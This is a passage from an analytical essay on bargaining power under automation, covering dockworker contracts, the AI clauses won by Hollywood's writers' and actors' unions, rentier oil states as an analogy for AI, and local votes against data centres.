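A common criticism of these bargains is that dockworkers won good terms for existing members to leave without securing a future for the occupation. The agreements of the 1960s largely fit it. They paid people to retire, guaranteed the incomes of those who stayed, and excluded most of the people who might have replaced them.

But the union secured a future for a much smaller occupation, which still exists more than sixty years later and pays very well. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet 7* (2025) puts average earnings at $225,848 for fully registered Pacific longshore workers paid for at least 2,000 hours a year. Employers publish such figures to show how generous they are, and the average leaves out workers paid for fewer hours.

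Of the four grades of constraint, the 1960 agreement was compensation, and the 2025 rule on crane operators is a binding term of use. The ban on full automation is only a delay, though the union has renewed it once and may do so again in 2030.

### Who paid

Estimates of what the 2025 contract costs employers vary widely. Harold Daggett, the union's president, claimed $35 billion. An industry executive quoted by the Journal of Commerce (2024) put the extra labour costs at more than $19 billion and said that American consumers would bear them. The magazine's own analysis, which S&P Global published, came to $4.95 billion by 2030.

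The lowest estimate fits the pay scale best. A dockworker on the top rate who works 2,000 hours a year will earn $190,000 more over six years than if pay had stayed at $39 an hour. That comes to about $4.6 billion for 24,000 workers and about $8.6 billion for 45,000. The larger estimates must therefore either include much besides basic pay or be too high. Shipping companies will probably pass on much of the cost, but it will be spread over so many goods that any one shopper will find it hard to notice.

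New dockworkers are also worse off for a while. Someone who started on 1 October 2025 earned $27 an hour, while experienced colleagues earned $50. If both work 2,000 hours a year, the newcomer will earn $124,000 less over four years, before both reach $63 an hour in October 2029. Boston's 1969 rule was harsher, because it excluded later recruits from the guaranteed income altogether.

The young men who would once have gone to work on the docks lost the most, but they are harder to identify because they were never hired. When the Pacific workforce shrank by about 5,000 between 1958 and 1975, the fund compensated men who already worked there but not these potential recruits, who had no vote on the agreement.

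## Hollywood writers, actors and other unions bargaining over AI

Companies train generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound, on existing scripts and performances, whereas nobody needed recordings of dockworkers to build a container crane. The Hollywood unions have therefore had to bargain over both the use of AI to replace their members and the use of their members' past work to train it. They have won much more on replacement than on training.

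The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, and SAG-AFTRA represents film and television actors. Both unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which jointly represents the major studios and streaming services.

### The strikes of 2023

About 11,500 writers went on strike on 2 May 2023, and more than 160,000 SAG-AFTRA members joined them on 14 July, according to the industry magazine Production Sound & Video. The writers' strike lasted 148 days and the actors' lasted 118, so at least one union was on strike for 191 days in a row.

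The 2024 dock strike lasted three days, but film strikes work more slowly because studios can keep selling what they have already made. *Labor unrest defined Hollywood in 2023* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2024) reports that Meredith Stiehm, the WGA's president, never doubted that a strike would work but worried about whether members could hold out long enough.

Economists disagree about how much the strikes cost. Kevin Klowden of the Milken Institute, a think tank, estimated losses of $6 billion and told LAist that this was conservative. *Were Hollywood's Strikes Really a $6 Billion Loss?* reports that Jerry Nickelsburg, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put the loss as low as $1.4 billion. The unions' leverage depended on the cost to the studios. Confino (2023) reported in *Hollywood's strikes are bulldozing the economy to the tune of 17,000 jobs* that one major studio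 had cut its earnings forecast by $500 million.

The strikes were also about pay and income from streaming, but AI was one of the hardest issues to settle. John Rogers, who co-chairs the WGA's committee on AI, told the Guild's magazine, Written By, that the studios at first refused to discuss AI protections. Studios generally dislike writing rules for technology they have not yet used. Unions do better to settle the rules early, as the dockworkers did in 1960.

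### What the studios agreed to

Under the writers' contract, AI is not a writer and nothing it produces counts as "literary material". WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that a studio therefore cannot give a writer a machine-written screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats the writer as the first author. An AI draft also cannot reduce the writer's credit. Studios must tell writers when material they give them came from AI, and cannot require writers to use AI software. Writers may choose to use it if the studio consents.

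These rules remove one way of saving money with AI, but they do not prohibit AI scripts. A studio that could make a good film from a machine-written script without hiring a writer would owe no one a rewrite fee.

For actors, the main threat was the digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a performer's face or voice. The Authors Guild says that studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and then use the copies for any purpose. Under the 2023 contract, a producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at hiring if that is later. The producer must also describe each intended use in reasonably specific terms and get the actor's consent, signed separately from the rest of the actor's own contract. Producers must pay for most uses and may not use copies of background actors to avoid hiring them.

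Requiring actors' consent protects stars better than beginners. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* admits that a producer can refuse to hire an actor who will not be scanned. The union says that producers were already making scans a condition of work, often in the small print, and that actors now at least know about the scan before they accept a job.

The contract was weaker on "synthetic performers", characters that AI generates without copying any identifiable actor. Producers had to notify the union and bargain over possible compensation, as the law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted, but did not need anyone's consent. Some members had wanted a complete ban. In the Los Angeles Times article *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023), the union's leaders argued that even imperfect language would give them something to build on. Members approved the contract by 78.33% to 21.67%, according to SAG-AFTRA.

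### Training on past work

Neither the Writers Guild of America (WGA) nor the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a ban on training AI with its members' work or a right to payment for such use. The WGA's contract only reserves the guild's right to argue that the contract or other law forbids such training. SAG-AFTRA says it kept the same right, although its contract does not mention it. It told members that the courts and the US Copyright Office were still considering the question, and that it could return to the issue later.

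The unions raised AI training again in 2026 and won a right to information. If a studio licenses scripts or performances to train a commercial AI system, it must now tell the union in writing and, if asked, discuss the licence, including any payment to members, but it does not have to agree to pay. In the actors' contract, the duty covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for systems open to the public. A studio that trained a model for its own use would not have to notify the union under this clause.

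The unions are in a weak position against AI developers because a strike does not directly hurt a company that has never employed screenwriters. The studios own the copyright in most of the scripts, so the writers have also had to press the studios to defend it. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven entertainment companies asking them to do so. In October 2026 both unions joined musicians and directors in a court brief supporting The New York Times in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. They argued that AI companies had trained on members' work without consent. The courts may matter more to the dispute over training than anything the unions can win from their employers.

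### The 2026 contracts

Both unions reached new agreements in 2026 without a strike. The writers settled in April after three weeks of talks, as TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official* reports, and more than 90% of those voting approved the deal. The actors settled on 2 May. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that 91.42% of voters approved the deal, but only 19.25% of eligible members voted, about half the turnout of 2023.

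The writers kept their 2023 rules on AI and added little except the notice about training. The actors' rules changed more, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Use of AI | Actors' contract, 2023 | Actors' contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Protection unclear | Same protection as a scanned replica |
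| Replica that the actor supplies | Consent needed, pay negotiable | Consent, at least a day's minimum pay, and residuals (payments for reuse) where a live actor would earn them |
| Replica used to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films and shows that begin shooting from July 2027 |
| Replica used during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already consented to that use | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
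| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Notice, bargaining, and proof of "significant additional value" |
| Licensing performances to train AI | No rule | Notice and discussion |

The biggest argument was over synthetic performers. SAG-AFTRA wanted a "Tilly tax", named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Swezey (2026), in *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*, describes it as a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a human one. Studio sources told the trade publication TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

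The studios agreed not to put a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it adds "significant additional value". The synthetic performer must also be better than a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the two sides did not define "significant additional value". If they disagree about a particular film, SAG-AFTRA can take the case to an arbitrator and ask for damages greater than the pay a human actor would have received.

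How well this deters studios depends on the damages. Suppose an actor would cost $100,000 and a synthetic performer $10,000. A tax equal to the actor's pay would raise the cost of the synthetic performer to $110,000, so no studio would use one just to save money. Under the actual contract, a studio that breaks the rule saves $90,000 but may lose in arbitration. If the arbitrator awards the actor's pay of $100,000, breaking the rule is profitable unless the studio has at least a 90% chance of losing. If the award is $300,000, a 30% chance is enough to deter it. Legal fees and delay add to the risk. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, and argues that uncertainty "is itself a deterrent". That is plausible while nobody knows how arbitrators will rule, but a few rulings in the studios' favour would remove much of the uncertainty.

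In France 24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), Crabtree-Ireland told AFP that the 2023 strikes had helped to "reset" relations with the studios. His account fits the power view. The studios conceded little on AI in 2023 until the strikes had cost them a great deal, and in 2026 they knew what another refusal might cost. But in return they got contracts that run for four years instead of the usual three, which they had proposed to make the industry more stable. Media City Groove reports that some actors objected to being locked in for so long while AI was changing so fast.

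The studios also agreed to AI terms with other groups. The Directors Guild won more authority over AI-generated footage and an employer-funded training programme, as Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* explains. SAG-AFTRA had already won rules on consent and pay from advertisers in 2025. In October 2026 its members approved contracts for television animation. These expanded their protections against AI, according to Lang (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*.

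### Have the clauses held?

The limited evidence suggests that studios followed the writers' AI rules at first. After meeting every major studio under the 2023 contract, the WGA said it had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate scripts or assigning writers to work on AI material. This is some evidence of compliance, since the Guild has a reason to look for violations, but the Guild relies heavily on what studios disclose and what members report.

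The studios are using AI for other work. In August 2026 Semafor reported a Los Angeles Times finding that more than 10% of Hollywood job adverts were related to AI. An executive told the newspaper that studios "never talk about it in public" because audiences are sceptical. Most of the contract rules concern writing and performing, so a studio can use a lot of AI without breaking them.

The rules on synthetic performers have been tested less. In July 2026 The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* reported that Norwood would star in a film. SAG-AFTRA has said of Norwood that audiences are not interested in computer-generated content "untethered from the human experience". If the union is right, audiences' lack of interest will protect actors better than the contract can, but if it is wrong, the contract still binds only the companies that signed it.

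### Fewer jobs, but probably not because of AI

The clauses have not prevented a severe loss of work. American employment in film and video production fell from 223,800 in May 2024 to 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The February figure was preliminary and 15,000 lower than January's, so the true fall may be smaller. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) reports that film, television and sound employment in California has dropped by 29.6% since late 2022, and says that the state's creative economy is shrinking "But Not Because of AI".

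The main reason is that studios are producing less. Television production boomed while companies were launching streaming services. In 2022 investors saw that streaming growth was slowing and began to care more about profit, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. Cinemas had also not recovered from the pandemic.

Figures from Los Angeles support this explanation. TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024* counts 157 scripted productions shot in the county and released in 2024, down 31% from 228 in 2022. Over roughly the same period, the county's film industry jobs fell 30%, from 142,000 to about 100,000. If AI had been replacing many workers, employment should have fallen faster than production. The comparison is crude, because productions vary in size and the job figures include other kinds of work, but it suggests that AI caused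 few of the job losses before 2025.

AI may have mattered more since then. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* blames it for part of the loss of 6,700 film and sound jobs in Los Angeles County in the year to May 2026. Its evidence is a cryptocurrency news site's claim that AI can cut animation production costs by up to 90%, which does not show that AI caused these losses. Los Angeles was also still losing production, with filming days falling from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025 (The Washington Times, 2026).

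Whatever its cause, the contraction weakens the unions, since a studio that plans to make fewer shows loses less from a strike. It also left fewer writers in work while medical costs were rising. Their health fund was in trouble, and repairing it became a main aim of the 2026 talks. The WGA expects the companies to contribute an extra $280 million to the fund over four years. Most of the writers' minimum pay rates will rise by only 1.5% in the first year. The actors will get 3% a year, compared with 7% in the first year after their strike.

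### Why most workers cannot copy Hollywood

Hollywood's unions negotiate with all the major studios at once, so any limits on AI that one studio accepts also bind its main rivals. Most American unions bargain with one company at a time, and fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. Few workers in other industries have famous colleagues who can draw news coverage to a picket line.

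Two think tanks propose laws to spread collective bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need unions to win protection. It points out that unions have already negotiated limits on surveillance and safeguards against displacement. It supports the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier for workers to form unions.

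A month earlier, the Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argued that more union members are sometimes not enough. Under sectoral bargaining, one agreement sets terms for a whole industry, including companies whose workers have no union. This would solve the problem of competition within the industry, much as the master contract does for Atlantic ports. It would be less effective against the problem described in *The AI Layoff Trap*, where laid-off workers buy less from companies in every industry.

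Hollywood and the ports are encouraging examples of bargaining across many employers, but the unions there could shut down most of their industry. A law can extend an agreement to a warehouse or call centre that has no union, but it doesn't by itself give the workers there the power to strike for a good one. They would need the government to set the terms, or at least to make employers negotiate seriously, so they would depend more on their votes than on their ability to stop work.

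### Outsiders and the next strike

Union contracts protect only the people they cover. A studio's promise to SAG-AFTRA does not help a teacher whose voice someone copies, or a young actor who never gets a first part. The unions therefore also seek laws that would protect everyone. SAG-AFTRA supports the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would let people control AI copies of their voice and likeness. *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) reports on an open letter from the union's members urging Congress to pass it. Crabtree-Ireland still calls collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. The 2023 contracts support the claim about speed, since the unions obtained enforceable rules within months. The NO FAKES Act would help only people whose voice or likeness someone copies, so an actor who loses a part to an entirely synthetic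 performer would need a different law.

Another objection is that strikes will stop working once studios can make films without the strikers. In the bargaining model, the firm's fallback would then rise from 40 to 90. SAG-AFTRA has tried to keep the fallback low through its contract, which bars studios from using replicas to replace striking actors. The contract's rule on synthetic performers is meant to prevent studios from building up an alternative workforce. The union also relies on audiences preferring human actors, which would keep the fallback low even if the technology were cheap.

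These are reasonable defences while the studios still need people. The protection against replicas may be weakest during a strike, when the union needs it most, because unions usually strike after a contract expires and it is uncertain how much of the clause would still bind the studios. The writers' contract ends on 1 May 2030 and the actors' on 30 June. If AI can make popular films by then, the unions will have to defend their rules with much less leverage than they had when they won them.

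## Oil states, where rulers need little from their people

Hollywood's unions had leverage because the studios still needed their members, but the rulers of some oil-producing countries need much less from the people they govern. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource, usually oil, rather than from taxing its people's work. Its government therefore loses little money if many of its people are ill, illiterate or unemployed.

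Scholars have made opposite predictions about how such governments treat their people. Rentier state theorists, who drew largely on the Middle East, expect rulers to keep the population quiet by spending oil money on schools, hospitals and other benefits. Economists and political scientists who model the choices of self-interested rulers expect them to neglect their people, because in these models healthy and educated people add little to an oil ruler's income and are better able to organise against the government. Both sides assume that rulers want to stay in power, but they disagree about whether ordinary people are dangerous enough to be worth spending money on.

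### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Each prediction fits at least one country. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman, on the Arabian Peninsula, with Equatorial Guinea, in central Africa. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades. From 1995 to 2014, both received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource income.

| Deaths per thousand births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average, 2010 |
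|---|---|---|---|
| Oman (child deaths) | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea (infant deaths) | 263 | 109 | 89 |

The two rows use different measures. Child deaths normally cover the first five years of life and infant deaths only the first, so the gap in 2010 would be at least as wide if both rows counted child deaths. But the comparison over time is unfair to Equatorial Guinea, because it began producing oil on a large scale only in the mid-1990s, while Oman had oil money for almost the whole period. Even so, after some fifteen years of oil income, Equatorial Guinea still had a higher infant death rate than the average for sub-Saharan Africa, where most countries were much poorer. A small group around the president, Teodoro Obiang, controlled the money.

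### How Oman changed course

Oman also looked like a case of neglect at first. After oil was discovered in the mid-1960s, Sultan Said repeatedly stalled health and education projects, which annoyed his British advisers. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because "you educated the people". In 1968, defence took 75% of the budget, health 1.3% and education 0.8%.

By then Said faced a rebellion that had begun in 1965 in Dhofar, a southern region. In 1968 its leaders adopted Marxism and set out to take over the whole country. Hunger and the promise of a better life mattered more to most of their followers than Marxist theory. In 1969 another group began to organise on the Omani mainland, and in 1970 it attacked the armed forces there. That July Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support.

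Qaboos ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Oman had 750 pupils in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of the year. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Government spending more than doubled in 1971, but oil income was growing so fast that the budget stayed in surplus and Qaboos could pay for both schools and soldiers. In 1975 defence and security still took 45% of a budget that had grown more than tenfold in four years. The government defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976.

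Eibl and Hertog base this account partly on confidential British reports that Qaboos linked rapid development to the stability of his rule. The diplomats had criticised Said freely, so they would probably have complained about Qaboos too if he had resisted spending. But they also wanted the spending themselves, and Britain strongly influenced Omani affairs, which makes Oman a special case.

The threat of revolution was not enough on its own. Said faced the same rebels as his son and refused to change, even though his advisers told him schools and hospitals would strengthen his position. The policy changed only when people who took the danger more seriously removed him.

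On the four-grade scale, Omanis received compensation. The rebels did not get the republic they wanted, and Qaboos kept control of the oil. Yet the benefits outlasted the rebellion by decades, contrary to Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, in which rulers stop paying handouts as soon as the threat has passed. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes are hard to withdraw because opponents could mobilise people against the cuts. Keeping the programmes is also cheaper for an oil ruler than for an elite that would have to tax itself.

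### Does fear produce welfare elsewhere?

To find out whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog used ratings of opposition movements around the world. They looked for movements that had mass support, wanted to change the system of government and posed a substantial threat to the regime. They separated those that wanted to take over the central government from those that wanted to break away from it. They counted a country as oil-rich if it had consistently earned at least $500 per person a year from oil.

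For the countries facing a threat, they estimated what would have happened without one. Their method, called generalised synthetic control, uses countries without a threat to build a comparison that follows the same path as the threatened country before the threat appeared. If 40% of teenagers in the threatened country attend secondary school fifteen years after a movement appears, compared with 25% in the comparison, the estimated effect of the threat is 15 percentage points.

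That was roughly the average effect in oil-rich countries where a movement wanted to take over the central government. Access to good healthcare and education also became more equal, although the results for primary schooling were mixed. Eibl and Hertog found no consistent improvement in oil-poor countries or in response to separatists. A poor government that spends more on its army has less left for schools, and better schools may do little to satisfy people who want their own state. A second statistical method gave broadly similar results.

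The main reason to doubt these results is that threats do not arise at random. Neglect may cause revolts, and a country with very poor schools has more room to improve. Eibl and Hertog reply that the threatened countries and the countries they were compared with followed similar trends before the threats began. The sample is also small, with secondary schooling figures for only 52 threatened countries, including both oil-rich and oil-poor ones.

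The effect also seems to depend on what the movement wants. It appears for left-wing movements, the most common kind in the data, but not for religious or fascist ones. There were too few religious and fascist movements to be sure, but rulers may offer welfare mainly to opponents who demand it. Oil-rich governments also increased repression after every type of threat, even when they expanded welfare.

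Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat treat their people worse than rulers without oil do. Many earlier studies had found that oil goes with worse health and education, but most compared countries with similar national incomes. Oil can raise a country's income quickly, long before the country has trained the doctors and teachers that others with that income already have. An oil state can therefore look bad in such a comparison even if oil has improved its people's lives.

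Smith (2013) avoided this problem in *The Resource Curse Exorcised* by following countries before and after major discoveries of oil and other resources since 1950. Average income and education rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions became weaker. If this is right, Equatorial Guinea is a warning but not typical, and people in resource-rich countries are more likely to lose political power than to become poorer.

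### Does oil keep dictators in power?

It is disputed whether oil reduces people's political power. The "resource curse" covers several harms, including slow growth and civil war, but the claim most relevant to political power is that oil helps undemocratic governments survive. They can use oil money to keep taxes low and reward supporters, so fewer people have a reason to demand a say in government.

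Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries, such as the many between Saudi Arabia and Denmark. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using records from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to depend more on resources, and in some tests countries became more democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight showed the pattern expected if this reliance harmed democracy.

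Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the 1970s but wrong about the decades since. Their figures for the yearly rate of transitions to democracy show the change.

| Oil income per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| At least $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
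| At least $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to whether countries became democratic. Afterwards, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice their earlier rate, while the rate for oil producers did not rise. At the later rates, a country with little oil would have a 53% chance of becoming democratic within 20 years, compared with 27% for an oil producer and 14% for a major one.

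The figures also show why looking at one country at a time can mislead. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries went much further, so the oil states' gains alone are not evidence against an oil curse. Andersen and Ross also repeated Haber and Menaldo's comparison of oil producers with their neighbours, this time allowing for a change in 1980. Oil became less favourable to democracy after that date in all four versions of the test, and the change was statistically significant in three.

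Andersen and Ross think the reason is that governments took control of the oil. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. During the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and prices soared. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They admit that they cannot prove this explanation without better records of when each country took over its oil.

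Their reply is convincing about the timing, but the effect may be small. In one of their calculations, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years, or by nearly five points if the change dates from 1984 instead of 1980. They think these figures are too low because the calculation includes countries that were already democratic, where other research finds no harm. Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), finds robust evidence that oil makes undemocratic governments last longer.

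### When democracy came first

If oil mainly protects whoever already holds power, its effect should depend on who that is. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested this in 12 developing countries by examining what happened after oil discoveries peaked and later finds became smaller or rarer. They expected rulers to tighten their control over what remained unless democratic institutions stopped them. Like Eibl and Hertog, they compared each country with a combination of others that had followed a similar path before the peak.

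Only India and Colombia were highly democratic before the peak, and neither showed a clear change afterwards. Six countries, including Cameroon and Sudan, ended up less democratic than their comparisons. Brazil fell behind but caught up within about a decade, and the results for Mexico and Tunisia were unclear.

Gabon did better than its comparison, but Masi and Ricciuti do not credit oil for this. In 1990, violent demonstrations and strikes by students and workers forced President Bongo to negotiate with the opposition. He agreed to freedom of assembly and the press, and the country adopted a multi-party system. Mobilisation could therefore win concessions in an oil state, although Gabon remained closer to autocracy than democracy for most of the following years.

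Two countries are weak evidence that democracy protects against oil's effects, and some of the comparisons are strained. The comparison for Vietnam, for instance, is about 36% Bulgaria and 30% Mali, both of which became democracies in the early 1990s. The study attributes Vietnam's failure to democratise to oil, but a Communist Party that had recently won a war might have kept power without it.

Norway was not in the sample, but it is the best-known case of a democracy that became rich from oil. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, explain that the country already had a long democratic tradition and an efficient civil service when it began producing oil in the 1970s. Earlier in the century, industries built on hydroelectric power had produced a strong labour movement, which wanted the country's resources to benefit everyone. No group could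 easily take the oil money for itself, because so many groups had a say in politics.

Majority rule also affected how Norway spent the money. Suppose five people earn 20, 20, 30, 30 and 100, and the government has 100 of oil money to distribute. If it cuts taxes in proportion to income, they receive 10, 10, 15, 15 and 50. If it spends the money on services everyone uses equally, each receives 20. Four of the five do better with services. Mehlum and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why Norway has generous public healthcare and expensive petrol, while many less democratic oil exporters offer influential groups cheap petrol and give most people poor healthcare.

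Norway also saves on a large scale. Its oil fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, according to NBIM's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026). That is about 4 million kroner for each Norwegian. Norway falls in the highest of the four grades because the public owns the wealth and elected governments decide how to use it.

However, democracy does not guarantee good management. VoxEU praises Norway's handling of oil but says that its management of fish "left much to be desired". The chapter *Avoiding the resource curse?* concludes that Norway still relies so heavily on oil and gas that it is hard to say whether the country has escaped the resource curse.

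Norway's government also still needs its people. Oil provides only about 30% of state revenue, and the country has come to depend on the work of more of its people since it struck oil. The share of women who were in the labour force roughly doubled between the 1950s and 2006, to nearly 80%, partly because public childcare made it easier for mothers to take jobs. Norwegian democracy survived great oil wealth while workers and taxpayers still had leverage, so its survival does not show that democracy can last without that leverage.

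### What oil can and cannot tell us about AI

The 30% figure comes from The Intelligence Curse, an essay series in which Drago and Rudolf Laine use rentier states to predict how governments would treat people whose work AI had replaced. Some versions of this comparison make oil states sound worse than they are. In *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

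The oil evidence supports the more limited warning that a government with its own source of income can put off sharing power for longer. Such a government may still look after its people if it fears them or if they already control it through elections. The warning also concerns governments that collect the money themselves, whereas income from AI goes first to private companies, which governments would have to tax or take over. Unlike an oil field, an AI company may be able to move at least part of its business abroad to avoid this.

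Oil states also sell much of their oil to foreigners, so their rulers can let their own people grow poor without losing many customers. If AI replaced workers in most countries at once, companies would lose customers at home and abroad, as *The AI Layoff Trap* describes. Owners would then have some reason to keep ordinary people solvent, at least while companies depended on them as customers.

The effects of oil's limited supply are less certain. The Intelligence Curse argues that it gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the workers those industries need, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, and that AI would give them no such reason. But Masi and Ricciuti expected rulers to hold on to power more tightly as discoveries dwindled, and democracy did fall behind in half of the countries they studied. An income that never ran out would remove both the pressure to prepare for the future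 and the competition for what was left.

The most worrying difference is that oil states still need some workers and soldiers. Strikes helped to open up politics in Gabon, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or change sides. Eibl and Hertog count such defections among the risks of repression that make welfare more attractive. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to reduce these risks. If they are right, the threat that persuaded Qaboos to build schools might not persuade a ruler who had these technologies.

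## Local votes against data centres and the federal response

AI companies can move some of their business abroad, but they still need data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Each one needs a particular piece of land, permits, a lot of electricity and usually a lot of water. Local councils decide how landowners may use their land, and local utilities often supply the water and power. Residents who can vote for the council or put a measure on the ballot can therefore obstruct an AI company, even if it has never employed any of them.

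This leverage is greatest before a council approves a project. In September 2025 the council of Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, rezoned 320 acres of farmland so that a Texas company, Applied Digital, could build a multibillion-dollar data centre. Greenwood (2026) notes in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that a later ballot measure on large projects would not have affected the Harwood data centre.

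A town also has little leverage if the company can easily build elsewhere. Suppose a site in one town is worth 100 to a company and its next-best site is worth 95. The town can demand concessions worth up to 5 before the company leaves. If other towns refuse the company and its best remaining alternative is worth only 60, the town can demand up to 40. Each refusal therefore strengthens every other town's bargaining position, but it also increases what a town can gain by accepting when others refuse.

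Companies can reduce their dependence on the grid by generating their own power. Developers have proposed about 90 gigawatts of gas plants at data centres, roughly the output of 90 large nuclear reactors, according to Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). These plants still need land and permits, so they reduce a utility's control over a project more than a local council's.

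### How widespread is the opposition?

In a poll by the energy news outlet Heatmap, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) also reports disputes in hundreds of towns. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Gallup found similar opposition, about seven in ten. Both polls asked about local construction, which people can oppose even if they use AI every day and would accept a data centre in the next county.

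Edwards (2026) explains in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that the most common complaints concern electricity bills, water and noise. People in Harwood also worried about air quality, traffic and the town's character. The concern about electricity has some basis, since data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and the Department of Energy has projected a share of between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Losing work to AI worries many Americans in other settings, but that fear is not prominent in these accounts.

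### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 voters decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Late on election night, with officials still counting votes, a tracking website had 33 restrictions passed or leading, according to Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). CNBC later counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and Fortune counted 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). In both later counts, the industry won only in Harwood.

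Williams (2026) reports in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* that the successful measures included bans, temporary moratoriums and other limits on construction. A moratorium only delays projects, whereas a ban can block them indefinitely, although a later vote could repeal it. A state can also override local rules by passing its own law on the same matter, which lawyers call pre-emption.

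Harwood's measure was one of the milder ones. It would have required an independent review of the technical information on large projects, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city could approve them. The council could still have approved a project after following these steps. Voters rejected the measure by 325 to 105.

Harwood's mayor, who had opposed the measure, said the result was not a simple referendum on data centres. The residents who proposed the measure blamed the result on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). On either account, the vote is weak evidence that Harwood welcomes data centres.

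These victories cover only a small part of the country, since most of the nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States held no vote on the subject. But most of those places also lack the land or power that data centres need, so bans in the best locations could have a disproportionate effect.

### Congress acts within a month

Four weeks after the ballot measures, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). It makes many kinds of energy and infrastructure projects easier to build and makes data centres pay more for their electricity supply. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. The president signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

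Two Democratic and two Republican senators had already introduced the Act in September, so the ballot measures cannot explain why it exists. Efforts to make data centres pay for the grid began even earlier. In March the White House persuaded some of the largest data-centre companies to promise to cover their own power costs. The pledge grew from seven signatories to 200, including utilities and governors, but Latitude Media judged that it had "no real teeth". In July a House committee approved a separate bill on data centres and electricity costs, as Davidson (2026) reports in *House committee approves data center energy bill*. It would have required states to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power plants and lines they need, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*.

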